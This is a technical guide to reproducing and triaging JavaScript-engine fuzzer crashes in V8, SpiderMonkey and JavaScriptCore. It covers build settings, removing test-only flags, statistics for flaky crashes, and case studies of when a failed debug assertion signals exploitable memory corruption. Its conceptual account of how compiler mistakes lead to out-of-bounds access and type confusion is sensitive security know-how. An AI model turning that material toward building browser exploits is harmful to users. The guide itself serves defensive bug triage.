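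To find the change that made a crash disappear, a tester can confirm that the script still crashes on the old revision, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the latest revision known to crash and the earliest known not to. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough for about 1,000 revisions. ClusterFuzz does this automatically. It found that a null dereference in `StackMemory::base`, reported on Chromium's tracker, disappeared between revisions 99654 and 99655, so a developer has very little code to read.

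It is safer to attach the build's `args.gn` file than to list its settings in the report. The V8 fuzzing report lists settings that include ASan, heap verification and support for the fuzzer Fuzzilli. One line has curly quotation marks, which Chromium's build tool, GN, does not accept, so the list can't be an exact copy of the file that produced the build. Another line sets `optimise_for_fuzzing`, but Chromium spells this setting `optimize_for_fuzzing`, and GN only warns about a name it does not know. Chromium asks reporters for the contents of `args.gn`, along with the revision and the flags.

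Chromium's guide *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs* tells developers to copy the build settings, environment variables and command line from the ClusterFuzz report. If their own build does not crash, the guide suggests downloading the exact build in which ClusterFuzz found the crash.

Two "debug builds" can differ in many ways, as one WebKit bug shows. *Thread 1 "jsc" received signal SIGSEGV, Segmentation fault* (cjy096010, 2025), filed in February 2025, describes a 364-byte script that crashed JavaScriptCore's shell. Alexey Proskuryakov replied that he could not reproduce the crash with a plain debug build on macOS.

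The reporter had used Linux and compiled the debug build with `-O3`, a high optimisation level. The build also contained coverage instrumentation to record which parts of the engine a script reaches. Seven flags made the JIT compilers start much sooner than usual. In a later comment, cjy096010 suggested adding Fuzzilli's functions to the source code if the build failed.

Proskuryakov did not say whether he used the same flags, so any of these differences could explain his result. A plain debug build on Linux, run with the reporter's flags, would have tested the compiler settings alone. The stack trace contains only two addresses and no function names, so it doesn't help. The first address may belong to code from the JIT compiler.

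A crash can also depend on scripts that ran earlier. According to Cobalt's copy of V8's notes, Fuzzilli can reuse one `d8` process for many scripts because starting a new process for each one is slow. If an earlier script has damaged memory, the script in the crash report may run normally on its own. The tester then has to replay the earlier scripts in order.

### Checking that it is the same crash

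A debugger can stop a program for reasons other than a crash. *IPINT_LOCAL_SET crash* (bigsean123, February 2026) describes a JavaScriptCore crash whose location seemed to change when the script called the garbage collector. The debugger stopped in a WebAssembly function in two runs and in a system library in a third.

The stop reason in all three logs is SIGUSR1. On Linux, JavaScriptCore uses this signal to pause its own threads, for example during garbage collection. In the first two logs, the next instruction only adds 16 to a register, which cannot cause an invalid memory access. The debugger had probably stopped at a routine signal each time, and extra garbage collections would change the timing of these signals. A tester can configure the debugger not to stop on SIGUSR1 and wait for the real crash.

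bigsean123 later ran an ASan release build, which stopped in `WTFCrashWithInfo`, a function JavaScriptCore uses for deliberate aborts. Its caller was the WebAssembly compiler. According to the reporter, Apple's security team called the problem a simple stack exhaustion, although the abort in the ASan log does not look like one.

The reporter also concluded that the bug needed the JIT, because the script hung with the JIT off. But the reporter interrupted that run before it crashed or exited normally, so the script may just have been slow.

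### Build settings for the three engines

The settings below produce the four builds that a tester normally needs. V8's settings go in `args.gn`, SpiderMonkey's are options for its configuration step, and JavaScriptCore's are for WebKit's `build-jsc` script.

| Build | V8 | SpiderMonkey | JavaScriptCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | `is_debug = true` | `--enable-debug --disable-optimize` | `--debug` |
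| Release with assertions | `is_debug = false`, `dcheck_always_on = true` | `--enable-debug --enable-optimize` | `--release`, with `ASSERT_ENABLED=1` defined for the compiler |
| Release with ASan | `is_debug = false`, `dcheck_always_on = false`, `is_asan = true` | `--disable-debug --enable-optimize --enable-address-sanitizer` | `--release`, with the CMake option `-DENABLE_SANITIZERS=address` |
| Plain release | `is_debug = false`, `dcheck_always_on = false`, `is_asan = false` | `--disable-debug --enable-optimize` | `--release` |

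The build in the second row still counts as a debug build because its assertions are on. Chromium's advice to AI agents defines "Release" only by `is_debug` and `is_asan`, but Chrome's non-official builds have DCHECKs on by default, so it is best to set `dcheck_always_on = false` explicitly. The command `gn args out/release --list=dcheck_always_on` prints the value for the build in `out/release`.

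In SpiderMonkey's shell, the function `getBuildConfiguration()` returns the main settings, including whether the build is a debug build. V8 builds for Fuzzilli have a function that crashes on purpose so testers can check whether the fuzzer detects the crash. One of its options fails a DCHECK, which also tests whether DCHECKs are enabled.

A SpiderMonkey build from Mozilla's main development branch includes MOZ_DIAGNOSTIC_ASSERT even with `--disable-debug`, because source code from that branch counts as Nightly. The released browser does not include it.

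The tester needs both a plain release build and one with ASan. ASan may detect a bad access that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it slows the program down and changes where objects are in memory. *V8 POC Classification*, a guide for AI agents that analyse V8 crashes, requires a run on an ordinary release build without ASan for any potential security bug. The guide is available as a copy on third-party websites and appears to come from V8's repository, which does contain instructions of this kind. For example, V8's *[agents] Mandate local reproduction for vulnerability classification* allows agents to call a report a vulnerability only after they have reproduced it locally.

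### Why the same script behaves differently

Debug builds often add fields to objects to help with checks. Suppose an array is followed by one of these fields in a debug build and by a pointer in a release build. A write just past the end of the array would damage the field in the debug build and the pointer in the release build, so only the release build would crash when it used the pointer.

The symptoms can also be worse in the debug build. In *Is it safe to reuse code cache generated before a context snapshot*, a developer testing a prototype for V8 got an ordinary JavaScript error in release mode because a value had unexpectedly become `undefined`. In debug mode, the prototype crashed with an invalid memory access while compiling. The developer suspected the garbage collector or the concurrent compiler, which runs on a separate thread.

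When a JavaScript engine compiles optimised code in the background, timing can affect whether a crash reproduces. Suppose a script calls a function 10,000 times and a release build finishes all the calls in 2 milliseconds. If the compiler takes 10 milliseconds to produce optimised code, the script ends before that code is ready. A slower debug build may still be running and use the optimised code, so a bug in that code would appear only in the debug build. Calling the function a million times might reproduce the crash in the release build.

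A use-after-free may also require garbage collection to run between two particular steps of the script, and builds that use different amounts of memory will collect at different times.

Whether the build is 32-bit or 64-bit also matters. An array with 600 million elements of 8 bytes each needs 4.8 billion bytes. In a 32-bit program, the calculated size can wrap around to about 505 million, so the program may allocate too little memory. A 64-bit program calculates the size correctly. According to an older fuzzing guide for Chromium and V8, 32-bit x86 builds can reveal bugs that 64-bit builds don't.

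Even two 64-bit builds of V8 can treat numbers differently. V8 stores small integers directly in a reference, using 31 or 32 bits depending on the build, so the largest is either 1,073,741,823 or 2,147,483,647. A script that uses 1.5 billion will therefore run different engine code in the two kinds of build.

### One test case on four builds

In this invented case, a script shortens an array while a built-in function is copying it. A debug build stops at `DCHECK(index < length_)`. Each row gives a possible set of results for all four builds:

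| Debug | Release with assertions | Release with ASan | Plain release | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCHECK fails | Same DCHECK fails | heap-buffer-overflow | Segmentation fault during a later garbage collection | Memory corruption that also happens in a release build |
| DCHECK fails | Same DCHECK fails | No error | Segmentation fault at a different address each time | Memory corruption that ASan missed |
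| DCHECK fails | Same DCHECK fails | "Check failed" | Deliberate abort at the same line | A later CHECK stops the program |
| DCHECK fails | No failure | No error | No crash | The wrong state arises only in the debug build, at least with this script |

The heap-buffer-overflow is the clearest result because ASan identifies the bad access and the plain build shows that ASan did not cause the crash. The tester should still compare the stack traces. If ASan stops in a function unrelated to the DCHECK, the script may have triggered two different bugs.

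If the plain build crashes but ASan finds nothing, ASan may have missed a bad memory access, either because it does not check JIT-compiled code or because its changes to the memory layout made the access harmless. The tester can run the plain build in a debugger and check the crashing instruction and the registers to rule out a null pointer or stack exhaustion.

A deliberate abort in both builds without assertions is usually good news, though other code may reach the same array without passing the CHECK.

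A bug may be harmful even if only the debug build crashes. In the last row, the release build with assertions also tested the DCHECK, and the condition was true. That build may have run too fast for a garbage collection to happen at the wrong moment, and a longer script might give it time. It is also worth checking that assertions were enabled.

More often, the assertion fails in both builds that contain it, while the other two finish normally. In that case, the wrong state probably arises in the release build as well, and the engine continues past it. To confirm this, the tester can temporarily replace the DCHECK with a line that prints a message and lets the program continue:

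```cpp
if (index >= length_) {
  fprintf(stderr, "index %zu, length %zu\n", index, length_);
}
```

If the plain release build prints "index 3, length 3", the tester can then check what the code does with index 3. If it prints nothing, the added print statement may have changed the timing, so it is worth running the build a few more times before concluding that the state doesn't arise.

### Removing test-only flags

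In one of Chromium's logs, a flaky V8 test ran with a dozen different flags, including ones that fix the random seed, stress the garbage collector and give scripts a `gc()` function. A web page cannot set any of these flags.

The tester removes one flag and runs the script again. If it still crashes, the flag stays off. Otherwise the tester puts the flag back and tries the next one. At the end, every remaining flag is necessary, at least in combination with the others. Many of these flags only make something happen sooner, and ordinary JavaScript may have the same effect:

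| Flag | Effect | What to try without it |
|---|---|---|
| `--allow-natives-syntax` (V8) | Lets scripts call internal functions whose names start with `%` | Replace each function with ordinary JavaScript |
| `--expose-gc` (V8) | Adds the function `gc()` | Create many objects until V8 collects garbage |
| `--stress-incremental-marking` (V8) | Makes V8 do garbage-collection work more often | Run the script many times, or make it use more memory |
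| `--ion-eager` (SpiderMonkey) | Makes the optimising compiler start almost immediately | Call the function many more times |
| `--thresholdForJITSoon=10` (JavaScriptCore) | Lowers one of the thresholds for JIT compilation | Call the function many more times |

For the first row, *V8 POC Classification* gives the example of a fuzzer's script, which may call `%OptimizeFunctionOnNextCall(f)` to have V8 optimise the function `f`. The guide suggests calling `f` 10,000 times in a loop instead, which usually makes V8 optimise it without the internal function. Similarly, a script can replace `%ArrayBufferDetach(b)`, which takes the memory away from a buffer, by transferring the buffer in standard JavaScript. If the rewritten script still crashes, the crash does not depend on the internal function.

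If the crash disappears when ordinary JavaScript replaces the internal function, that function may have put the engine into a state that ordinary JavaScript cannot reach. The replacement may also have been a poor match. V8 may generate different code when it optimises a function after 10,000 calls instead of two, because it has seen more values.

Other flags turn on unfinished features. V8's `--future` enables several at once, so the guide tells agents to find the one responsible and check whether it is on by default in production. A command line may not show that experimental features are on, because other flags usually switch on the `--experimental` flag, according to its definition in V8. V8's output is a better place to check. In another of Chromium's test logs, V8 printed a warning that it was running with experimental features and that "Stability and security will suffer."

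Adding a flag can help find the cause of a crash. *Stale Read* (Haresign, 2024) describes a V8 bug that was easy to reproduce in production but that Haresign had not managed to reduce to a small script. The bug disappeared with `--no-maglev`, which turns off Maglev, one of V8's optimising compilers. Maglev is therefore the main suspect, but turning it off also changes when TurboFan runs, so the flag may only have hidden a bug elsewhere.

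Mozilla's list of SpiderMonkey flags for fuzzers, in a copy kept by the Tor Project, recommends `--fuzzing-safe` in all cases. The flag hides shell functions that would cause useless crashes if a fuzzer called them, but leaves others available, including `gczeal`. A script that crashes with `--fuzzing-safe` therefore may not work in a browser.

### V8's --run-as-security-poc option

V8's `--run-as-security-poc` option applies many of these restrictions together. "Poc" stands for proof of concept, a script that demonstrates a bug. Chromium's advice to AI agents requires the option for every proof of concept that uses `d8`, in addition to any other flags. If the script no longer works with the option, Chromium does not consider the bug a security bug.

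Chromium's advice does not explain what the option restricts. A shorter copy of *V8 POC Classification* names four flags that a tester can try separately if the crash disappears:

| Flag | What it restricts, judging by its name and V8's usage |
|---|---|
| `--disallow-unsafe-flags` | Flags that deliberately remove protections |
| `--disallow-developer-only-features` | Features meant only for V8's developers |
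| `--no-experimental` | Features that V8 does not yet consider ready |
| `--fuzzing` | Internal test functions that are unsuitable for fuzzers |

The guide gives these as examples, so the list may be incomplete, and V8's developers can change what the option includes.

Besides restricting scripts, `--fuzzing` has made V8 skip a check since November 2023. The check confirms whether V8 can reproducibly generate its code cache, a saved copy of compiled code. Fuzzers don't need this reproducibility, though production builds do. A crash that disappears with `--fuzzing` may therefore have come from a check that the flag skips.

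Suppose a script crashes `d8` with `--allow-natives-syntax --future`, but not when the tester adds `--run-as-security-poc`. The tester removes that option and adds the four flags it combines one at a time. If the crash disappears only with `--no-experimental`, it probably requires an unfinished feature. If it disappears only with `--fuzzing`, the tester should look at the script's `%` functions and try to replace them.

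A crash that still occurs with the option enabled may not occur in a release build, because the option limits flags and features but does not remove DCHECKs. The tester also has to run the script on a plain release build.

### From the shell to the browser

Once the script crashes a plain release build of the shell without test-only flags, the tester can put it in an HTML page and open the page in the browser. The tester first has to remove calls to shell functions such as `print`, because otherwise the script may stop with a ReferenceError before it reaches the bug.

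The browser should contain the same revision of the engine. Chrome shows its V8 version at `chrome://version`. If the bug is a few days old, the stable browser may not contain it yet, and a clean run there would be weak evidence that the next release is unaffected. Testing a browser built from the original revision distinguishes this case from a real difference between the shell and the browser.

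The browser may set different heap and stack limits, and its engine shares the process with the code that displays the page. It may also turn engine features on or off. Chrome enables some features for only a subset of users at first, so two people with the same version can have different settings. Firefox has preferences that control its JIT compilers.

A test case may also depend on flags for the browser itself. Chromium does not accept bugs that need an unsupported flag, and it counts `--single-process` and any flag with "unsafe" in its name as unsupported. Chrome normally runs web pages in separate processes from the main browser program, but `--single-process` runs them all in one. A crash that would normally end only one page could then bring down the whole browser.

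If the page does not crash, the tester can pass V8 flags to Chrome with `--js-flags`, starting with the flags used when the shell crashed. If the page crashes only with `--js-flags="--expose-gc"`, this suggests that the script's garbage collections otherwise happen at the wrong time in the browser. If no combination of flags causes a crash, the script may depend on something that exists only in the shell.

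### How many clean runs are enough

Some crashes happen only occasionally, even with the same build and flags. *Crash in CPPGC due to illegal memory access* (Zhang, 2024) describes a crash in one of V8's garbage collectors that was hard to reproduce. It occurred "from time to time with a low probability", even in a test that used a lot of memory.

If a script crashes with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does not crash in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A script that crashes in 5% of runs will finish 20 runs without a crash 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. The number of runs needed rises quickly for rarer crashes:

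| Chance of a crash per run | Clean runs needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Chromium's guide recommends `-runs=100` for certain ClusterFuzz reports, in case the crash is slightly flaky. This is enough for a script that crashes in 5% of runs, which has a 99.4% chance of crashing at least once. A script that crashes in 1% of runs still has a 37% chance of not crashing at all.

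The tester usually has to estimate *p* from the debug build. If the script crashed in 4 of 20 runs there, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 6%. Fourteen clean runs on the release build would be sufficient if the rate were 20%, but at 6% they would happen by chance about 44% of the time. The rate may also be much lower on the release build.

If none of *n* runs crashes, the true crash rate is probably below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, for example, a rate above 1% is unlikely.

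Unstable crashes also make it harder to tell which flags can be removed. Suppose eight flags have no effect on a crash, and the tester removes each one separately, with enough runs to reduce the risk of a misleading result to 5% per flag. The chance that at least one flag will wrongly appear necessary is 34%. Any flag whose removal seems to stop the crash is therefore worth retesting.

The formula also assumes the runs are independent, which is less likely if they all use the same random seed. In September 2023, a developer on V8's tracker (2023) could not reproduce a test failure locally, even with lower memory limits. A colleague asked whether the developer had tried the command in the test's output, which turned on a stress mode for the garbage collector and used ten random seeds. The stress mode makes rare timings more common, and the seeds change V8's random choices.

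The command in the Chromium log with the experimental-features warning allows a million seeds, but it stops after 120 seconds or at the first failure. The failed run in the log took about 1.7 seconds, and at that speed one process would finish about 69 runs before the time limit. If none failed, a failure rate above about 4% would be unlikely. Running several processes at once would lower that bound by completing more runs in the same time.

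ClusterFuzz sometimes reports a frequent crash without a reliable test case. In these cases, the Chromium project suggests changing the code that the stack trace points to and then watching the crash statistics for a couple of days. ClusterFuzz closes the report if the crash stops occurring. If a crash used to occur about once a day at random times, three days would pass without one about 5% of the time even if the change had no effect.

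## When a failed assertion leads to memory corruption, and why it often does not

A failed debug-only assertion matters for users' security only if all of these things are true:

- The shipped engine, with its normal settings, can reach the same wrong state.
- The release build continues past the point where the debug build stopped.
- The wrong value reaches an operation that needs it for safe access to memory. It might be an array index, an object's type or a record of which objects are still in use.
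- No later check catches the value first.
- An attacker can influence the result, for example what the engine writes or where.

The second condition almost always holds, since release builds omit the check. The other four are harder to meet. If each held independently for half of all failed assertions, only about 6% of the failures would meet all four. In practice the conditions are not independent. For instance, failures in code that handles array indexes supplied by a script tend to meet several of them together.

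### Assertions that ask too much

Sometimes the engine's state is fine and the assertion is wrong. Groß (2019), in *JSC*, reported a script that calls a function 10,000 times to read elements of a Uint32Array, an array of unsigned 32-bit integers. In a debug build, JavaScriptCore's optimising compiler failed an assertion while generating code for the function.

The compiler had apparently moved a type check to the start of the function and replaced it with one that also accepts an empty value. Its analysis then recorded the argument as "Uint32Array or empty", while the assertion required exactly a Uint32Array. Groß didn't think an empty value could occur there, and expected at most a null dereference if it did, but filed a security bug anyway in case the problem was more serious.

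Saam Barati, a JavaScriptCore developer, replied that it was not a security issue. The compiler's analysis is conservative, meaning it may list possibilities that never occur, and the assertion had wrongly required it to be precise. It would be dangerous for the analysis to leave out a type that can occur, because the compiler might then remove a type check that the program needs.

An assertion can also be correct in one program and wrong in another. Hölttä (2020), in *[bootstrapper] Remove erroneous DCHECK*, deleted a V8 check that adding a property to a certain object would not switch it to dictionary mode, a different way of storing properties. The condition held in Chrome, but another program could start V8 from a snapshot, a saved copy of its heap, in which the object was already in dictionary mode. The check then failed even though adding the property had not changed the mode.

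Other assertions test bookkeeping that nothing relies on yet. In December 2023, SpiderMonkey's developers were adding fuses, which are flags that record whether a script has changed some built-in behaviour. gkw found that two lines were enough to make a new assertion about one of them fail:

```js
Array.prototype[Symbol.iterator] = Array.prototype[Symbol.iterator];
[] = [];
```

The first line takes the function that steps through an array and replaces it with itself, so arrays work as before. The assertion still failed, because it required the fuse to be intact and the fuse had blown. A developer closed the report as a duplicate and removed the security restriction, because the engine did not yet depend on fuses for anything.

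That reason applied to SpiderMonkey at the time. Once compiled code relies on a fuse, the opposite mistake, in which the fuse stays intact after a real change, might let the engine skip a check it needs.

### States that only test code can reach

In July 2023, ddme reported that the assertion `isBoolean()` had failed in SpiderMonkey. It looked like type confusion, since the engine was about to read a value as true or false when it was something else. A developer ran the script more than 100 times with the reporter's flags and saw no crash. The reporter could reproduce the crash only inside the fuzzer Fuzzilli.

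The developer then asked whether the crash still occurred with `--fuzzing-safe`, the flag that hides shell functions unsuitable for fuzzing, and it did not. The reporter had meanwhile found a short, reliable script that passed names to `assertRecoveredOnBailout`, a testing function. Its second argument must be a constant boolean, and SpiderMonkey's compiler assumes that it is. A release build of the shell may well misread the value, but a web page cannot call the function, so Mozilla closed the report as invalid and paid no bounty.

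phambao1340 had found a less obvious case two months earlier. SpiderMonkey uses internal markers called magic values, for instance to show that a script has declared a variable but not yet given it a value. Scripts should never receive these markers. The shell function `shortestPaths`, which traces references between objects in the heap, gave a script access to the saved stack of a paused function. One of its entries was a magic value. When the engine later tried to convert the saved stack to text, it met the unexpected marker and an assertion failed.

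Matthew Gaudet, who handled the bug, concluded that ordinary scripts could not follow those paths through the heap, and marked `shortestPaths` as unsafe for fuzzing. Gaudet wondered whether the saved stack should be an ordinary array inside the engine, but it remained one.

This conclusion depends on how the marker reached the script. In a 2019 SpiderMonkey bug, a magic value reached the script in a much more dangerous way. Exploit-DB's *Spidermonkey* (2019), an entry in a public archive of exploits and vulnerability reports, describes how the engine's optimising compiler could leak this value, a different one from the marker above, to a running script. The leak happened when optimised code returned execution to slower code, which also happens in the shipped browser. According to the entry, an attacker could use the leaked value to corrupt memory.

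A tester who hits an assertion failure about magic values needs to know how the script obtained the value. If the only source is a shell function, the test setup is probably at fault. If optimised code leaked the value, the bug will remain after the tester removes the shell functions from the script.

### Later checks and unused values

CVE-2026-0899 is the clearest public example of a later check. Three CHECKs stopped V8 before it could use the wrong function's record. When STAR Labs deleted those CHECKs, other obstacles remained. For example, if the two functions that V8 confused took different numbers of arguments, V8 aborted when the script called one of them. An engine may run several separate checks between entering a wrong state and accessing memory, so an analyst who finds one check missing still has to trace the value further.

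It can be hard to tell whether a check exists in the browser users have. In November 2020, someone marked a SpiderMonkey report on Mozilla Bugzilla as security-sensitive because the assertion "can indicate JIT security issues". An automated comment lists the build as optimised and non-debug. The machine code at the crash writes 174 to address zero and then calls the system's abort function, which is how SpiderMonkey stops itself after a failed check at line 174 of a source file.

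The check was therefore active in a non-debug build. But that build came from Mozilla's main development branch, so the check may have been a MOZ_DIAGNOSTIC_ASSERT, which the released browser lacks.

A wrong value is also harmless if nothing uses it. The SpiderMonkey fuse comes close to this, since the engine maintained a flag that no other code depended on. To show that a value is unused, a developer has to check all the code that could read it, including code the test case never runs.

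### Wrong results

Some bugs only give a script the wrong answer. A report on WebKit's tracker describes one in JavaScriptCore. The report's script gives all objects an inherited property named "-1" with the value 1337. It then defines a function that returns `arguments[i]`, where `arguments` is the object that holds the values passed to the function. Before compilation, calling the function with −1 returns 1337, as it should. After a million calls with 42, JavaScriptCore has compiled the function, and the same call with −1 returns `undefined`.

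The compiled code contains a bounds check, which presumably found −1 out of bounds and returned `undefined` without looking for an inherited property. Skipping that lookup is a mistake, but the check also keeps the engine from reading the memory before the first argument. The reporter called the bug "a small correctness issue". No assertion failed. An assertion about how the compiler treats inherited properties might have caught the mistake, but its failure would not have meant that memory was corrupted.

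A wrong result can lead to memory corruption if the engine itself relies on it. For example, if the compiler miscalculates a number and uses it to decide whether an index can be out of bounds, it can remove a bounds check that is needed. Developers therefore need to know whether the engine or only the script uses the wrong number. If only the script uses it, the engine's memory is safe as long as the engine treats the number like any other input from a script.

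### CVE-2024-6613

A hang is another possible effect of a wrong state. CVE-2024-6613, a SpiderMonkey bug from 2024, could have caused one.

When a script throws an exception, SpiderMonkey builds a stack trace by going through its frames, the records it keeps for each function call in progress. The test case in Mozilla's bug report mixed JavaScript with WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, and an exception occurred while optimised code was returning execution to slower code.

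SpiderMonkey stores extra data about the function involved in such a return. It mistakenly used this data again after passing the WebAssembly frames. It went back to the first JavaScript frame instead of moving on to the next one, and could have repeated this forever. In a debug build, an assertion about the frames failed and stopped the program.

Jan de Mooij, who fixed the bug, called it "certainly sketchy" but wanted to see what optimised builds did before deciding whether it was security-sensitive. De Mooij then rated it sec-low, Mozilla's label for minor security bugs. Frederik Braun asked for more detail so that Mozilla could decide on a bounty.

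De Mooij explained that the loop has to end because SpiderMonkey collects at most 128 frames when it creates a stack trace for an exception. De Mooij had verified that a non-debug build would only produce an incorrect stack trace, with about 128 frames. Mozilla decided that the bug did not qualify for a bounty. It fixed the bug in Firefox 128, but not in Firefox 127 or the long-term support version, Firefox 115.

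Mozilla still assigned a CVE number, classed the bug as denial of service and credited the reporter. A CVE number therefore shows only that someone has decided to list a bug as a vulnerability, even a minor one, and not that the bug corrupts memory.

There is a strong case that this bug does not corrupt memory. It rests on the test of one script in a non-debug build and on the limit of 128 frames, which applies to any script that reaches the same loop while creating a stack trace.

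The result may not apply to other failures of the same assertion. After the fix, Nils Bars reopened the report because another test case still triggered the assertion in about 1 of 50 runs. De Mooij asked for a new report, since the other failure was probably a different bug. The assertion was fairly generic and had caught several bugs over the years.

### Confined damage and attacker influence

Memory corruption may stay inside V8's heap sandbox, as it did in STAR Labs' modified engine. Even then, the damage can be serious because an attacker can change the page's JavaScript objects.

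An attacker also needs some influence over the corrupted value. A JavaScriptCore report on Exploit-DB describes compiled code that left a value in a processor register, which other code then used as if it were something else. In the run the reporter examined, the register contained 0xffff000000000000, a constant that JavaScriptCore's compiled code uses to test quickly whether a value is an integer. A script cannot control this constant.

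In that run, the register held the constant because the compiler had last put it there, and the bug seemed able only to crash the page. The reporter pointed out that if the compiler generated different code, the register could contain other data, which an attacker might control. To rule out attacker influence, someone would have to work out what else the compiler could leave in the register.

### The JavaScriptCore callee assertion

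Another JavaScriptCore report leaves the security question open. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, found the bug, CVE-2019-8820, in 2019. Exploit-DB has a copy of the team's report. The original is issue 1924 on Project Zero's tracker, according to Keysight's *cve 2019 8820 Apple Safari WebKit JS Argument Object Type Confusion*.

The bug involves the `arguments` object, which records the function it belongs to (the callee). The test case contains a small function that stores its `arguments` object in a variable and never uses it. JavaScriptCore's compiler detected this and produced optimised code that would create the object only if execution had to return to slower code.

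To do so, the engine needed the callee, which the compiler had kept in a numbered storage slot. By the time execution returned to slower code, the compiler had reused that slot for the global object, which contains a script's global variables. JavaScriptCore therefore created the missing `arguments` object with the global object as its callee. A debug build checks that a callee is a function, so the assertion failed.

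A release build would store the global object in a field meant for a function. The reporter called this a type confusion and could imagine an exploit if code in the script, the garbage collector or another part of the engine later used the callee as a function. But the reporter wrote, "I have not verified that this is possible." Experiments were tedious because most changes to the script changed how the compiler assigned the slots, which made the bug disappear.

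Whether the failed assertion leads to memory corruption depends on how the rest of the engine treats a callee. Objects in JavaScriptCore's heap carry type information. Code that checks it would identify the global object and could handle it safely, but code that treats every callee as a function would read the wrong fields. Someone would have to check each place that uses the callee to see which kind of code it is.

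The public descriptions of the bug do not establish whether it can corrupt memory. CVE Find's *cve 2019 8820* refers to "multiple memory corruption issues" that Apple fixed in Safari 13.0.3 and iOS 13.2, so the wording covers a group of bugs. Keysight, whose products simulate attacks to test networks, rates this one 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale. That score reflects a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, but Keysight's description mentions only denial of service.

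A second JavaScriptCore bug from the same year was confirmed to have an effect outside developers' builds. *JavaScriptCore GetterSetter Type Confusion* (saelo, 2019) describes a script that crashed both `jsc` built from the newest source code and the copy that Apple shipped with macOS, whereas the callee report mentions crashes only in debug builds. The crash in the shipped copy does not establish whether the bug can corrupt memory.

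### Failed checks among 241 serious vulnerabilities

The strongest evidence that failed assertions can be dangerous is that Ma and colleagues counted 29 failed checks, or validation failures, among their 241 vulnerabilities. V8 had 19 of these, SpiderMonkey 7, JavaScriptCore 2 and ChakraCore 1. The researchers attribute the high numbers for V8 and SpiderMonkey to stricter assertions in debug builds.

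Of the 29, 19 (65.5%) can become memory-safety violations in release versions. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they determined this. They may have run the test cases on release builds, studied the fixes or relied on the developers' comments, and these methods differ in reliability. Their definition also doesn't separate debug-only assertions from deliberate aborts.

Ma and colleagues also studied how a small mistake leads to memory corruption. They traced 75 of the vulnerabilities, each with a working demonstration or a documented exploit, from the original mistake to the memory error. The mistake led directly to the memory error in 32 cases and passed through several stages of the engine first in the other 43.

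In 30 of those 43 chains, or 69.77%, the compiler left out a safety check because it had drawn a wrong conclusion about the program:

| What the compiler got wrong | What it left out | Result | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of values a number can have | A bounds check | Out-of-bounds access | 16 |
| The type of a value | A type check | Type confusion | 12 |
| Which changes the garbage collector must know about | A write barrier, which reports a changed reference to the collector | Use-after-free | 2 |

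CVE-2020-9802 in JavaScriptCore belongs in the first row. To save work, the compiler reused the result of an earlier calculation for a later one that was not equivalent. This produced a wrong number, from which another part of the compiler derived a wrong range. A third part then treated an index as always in bounds and removed the bounds check.

An assertion early in such a chain may check only that a number is within its expected range, on a line that doesn't touch memory. An analyst who reads only that function could reasonably call a failure there harmless, even though a bounds check elsewhere in the compiler depends on the number. JIT compilers were involved in 39 of the 43 chains, so assertions about a compiler's conclusions deserve particular care.

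A chain from a wrong range to memory corruption may work in one version of an engine and fail in the next. In November 2018, V8's developers fixed CVE-2019-5782, in which a wrong range led to the removal of a bounds check. CVE-2019-5755 involved the same kind of chain. In February 2019, the developers hardened bounds checks to make similar mistakes much harder to exploit. By November 2019, CVE-2019-13764 provided another way to turn a wrong range into an out-of-bounds access, through the calculation of an array's length.

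The same kind of range error could therefore go from exploitable to apparently harmless and back to exploitable during 2019. A developer who closed a report in March because of the hardened bounds checks would have had reason to reopen it in December.

### Why 65.5% is not a base rate

Ma and colleagues collected 1,215 candidate entries, mostly from public vulnerability records rather than from everything that fuzzers find. They discarded 638 as outdated and others for having too little technical detail, which left 371. Of these, they kept the 241 that had a CVSS score above 7.0 or had earned a bounty.

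This selection would exclude most harmless assertion failures. Neither gkw's fuse report nor ddme's boolean report had a CVE number or a bounty. The callee bug, which scored 8.8, would meet the threshold even though its reporter had not verified any memory corruption.

Counting only bugs that received a high score or a bounty can make failed assertions look more dangerous than they are. Suppose fuzzers find 1,000 failed assertions, of which 20 can lead to memory corruption. If 19 of those 20 and 10 of the 980 harmless ones receive a high score or a bounty, then 19 of the 29 bugs in the sample, or 65.5%, are dangerous, compared with 2% of everything the fuzzers found.

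Other base rates could give the same result. If 200 of the 1,000 failures were dangerous, and the sample included 190 of them and 100 of the harmless ones, the dangerous share would again be 65.5%. Nobody can calculate the base rate from the sample without knowing how many harmless failures the selection removed.

The sample is also small. Even if the 29 cases were a random selection of serious validation failures, the true share could plausibly be from about 47% to 80%.

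Ma and colleagues selected bugs with known exploits or demonstrations, and they define a chain as ending in a memory-safety violation. The compiler removed a safety check in 69.77% of the successful multi-stage chains. This figure does not measure how often a removed check leads to memory corruption, because the study leaves out cases where a check was removed and nothing happened.

The 65.5% figure is still useful for the narrower group of failed assertions that already have a high severity score or a bounty. It would be unwise to dismiss one of these because its only visible symptom is a message in a debug build. The study also gives a good reason to investigate a new, unexamined failure, but it does not provide a probability for it.

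### Shown harmless, or no way found

A developer who closes a report as harmless may have shown that the bug cannot corrupt memory, or may only have failed to find a way. The two can look the same in a bug tracker, but the first requires an argument that covers every script, including those that nobody has tried. The evidence depends on the reason:

| Reason for calling the failure harmless | Evidence needed | What could overturn it |
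|---|---|---|
| The assertion is too strict | An explanation of why the code that follows is correct in the state the assertion rejects | New code that relies on the stricter condition |
| Only test code can reach the state | The function or flag responsible, and a reason why ordinary scripts cannot have the same effect | Another route to the same state |
| A later check catches the value | A check in the release build on every path to a memory access | A faster path without the check |
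| Nothing uses the value | A review of all the code that could read it | A new use in a later version |
| The script only gets a wrong result, or hangs | Proof that the engine does not rely on the result, or that the loop cannot damage anything as it runs | A compiler stage that uses the result |
| An attacker has no influence | An account of every value that could be in that place | Code that leaves different data there |

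Barati's explanation of the Uint32Array assertion meets this standard fairly well. It gives the general reason why the compiler's list of types may be too long, so it does not depend on Groß's particular script. De Mooij's explanation of the frame loop also meets it, at least for stack traces, because the limit does not depend on the script.

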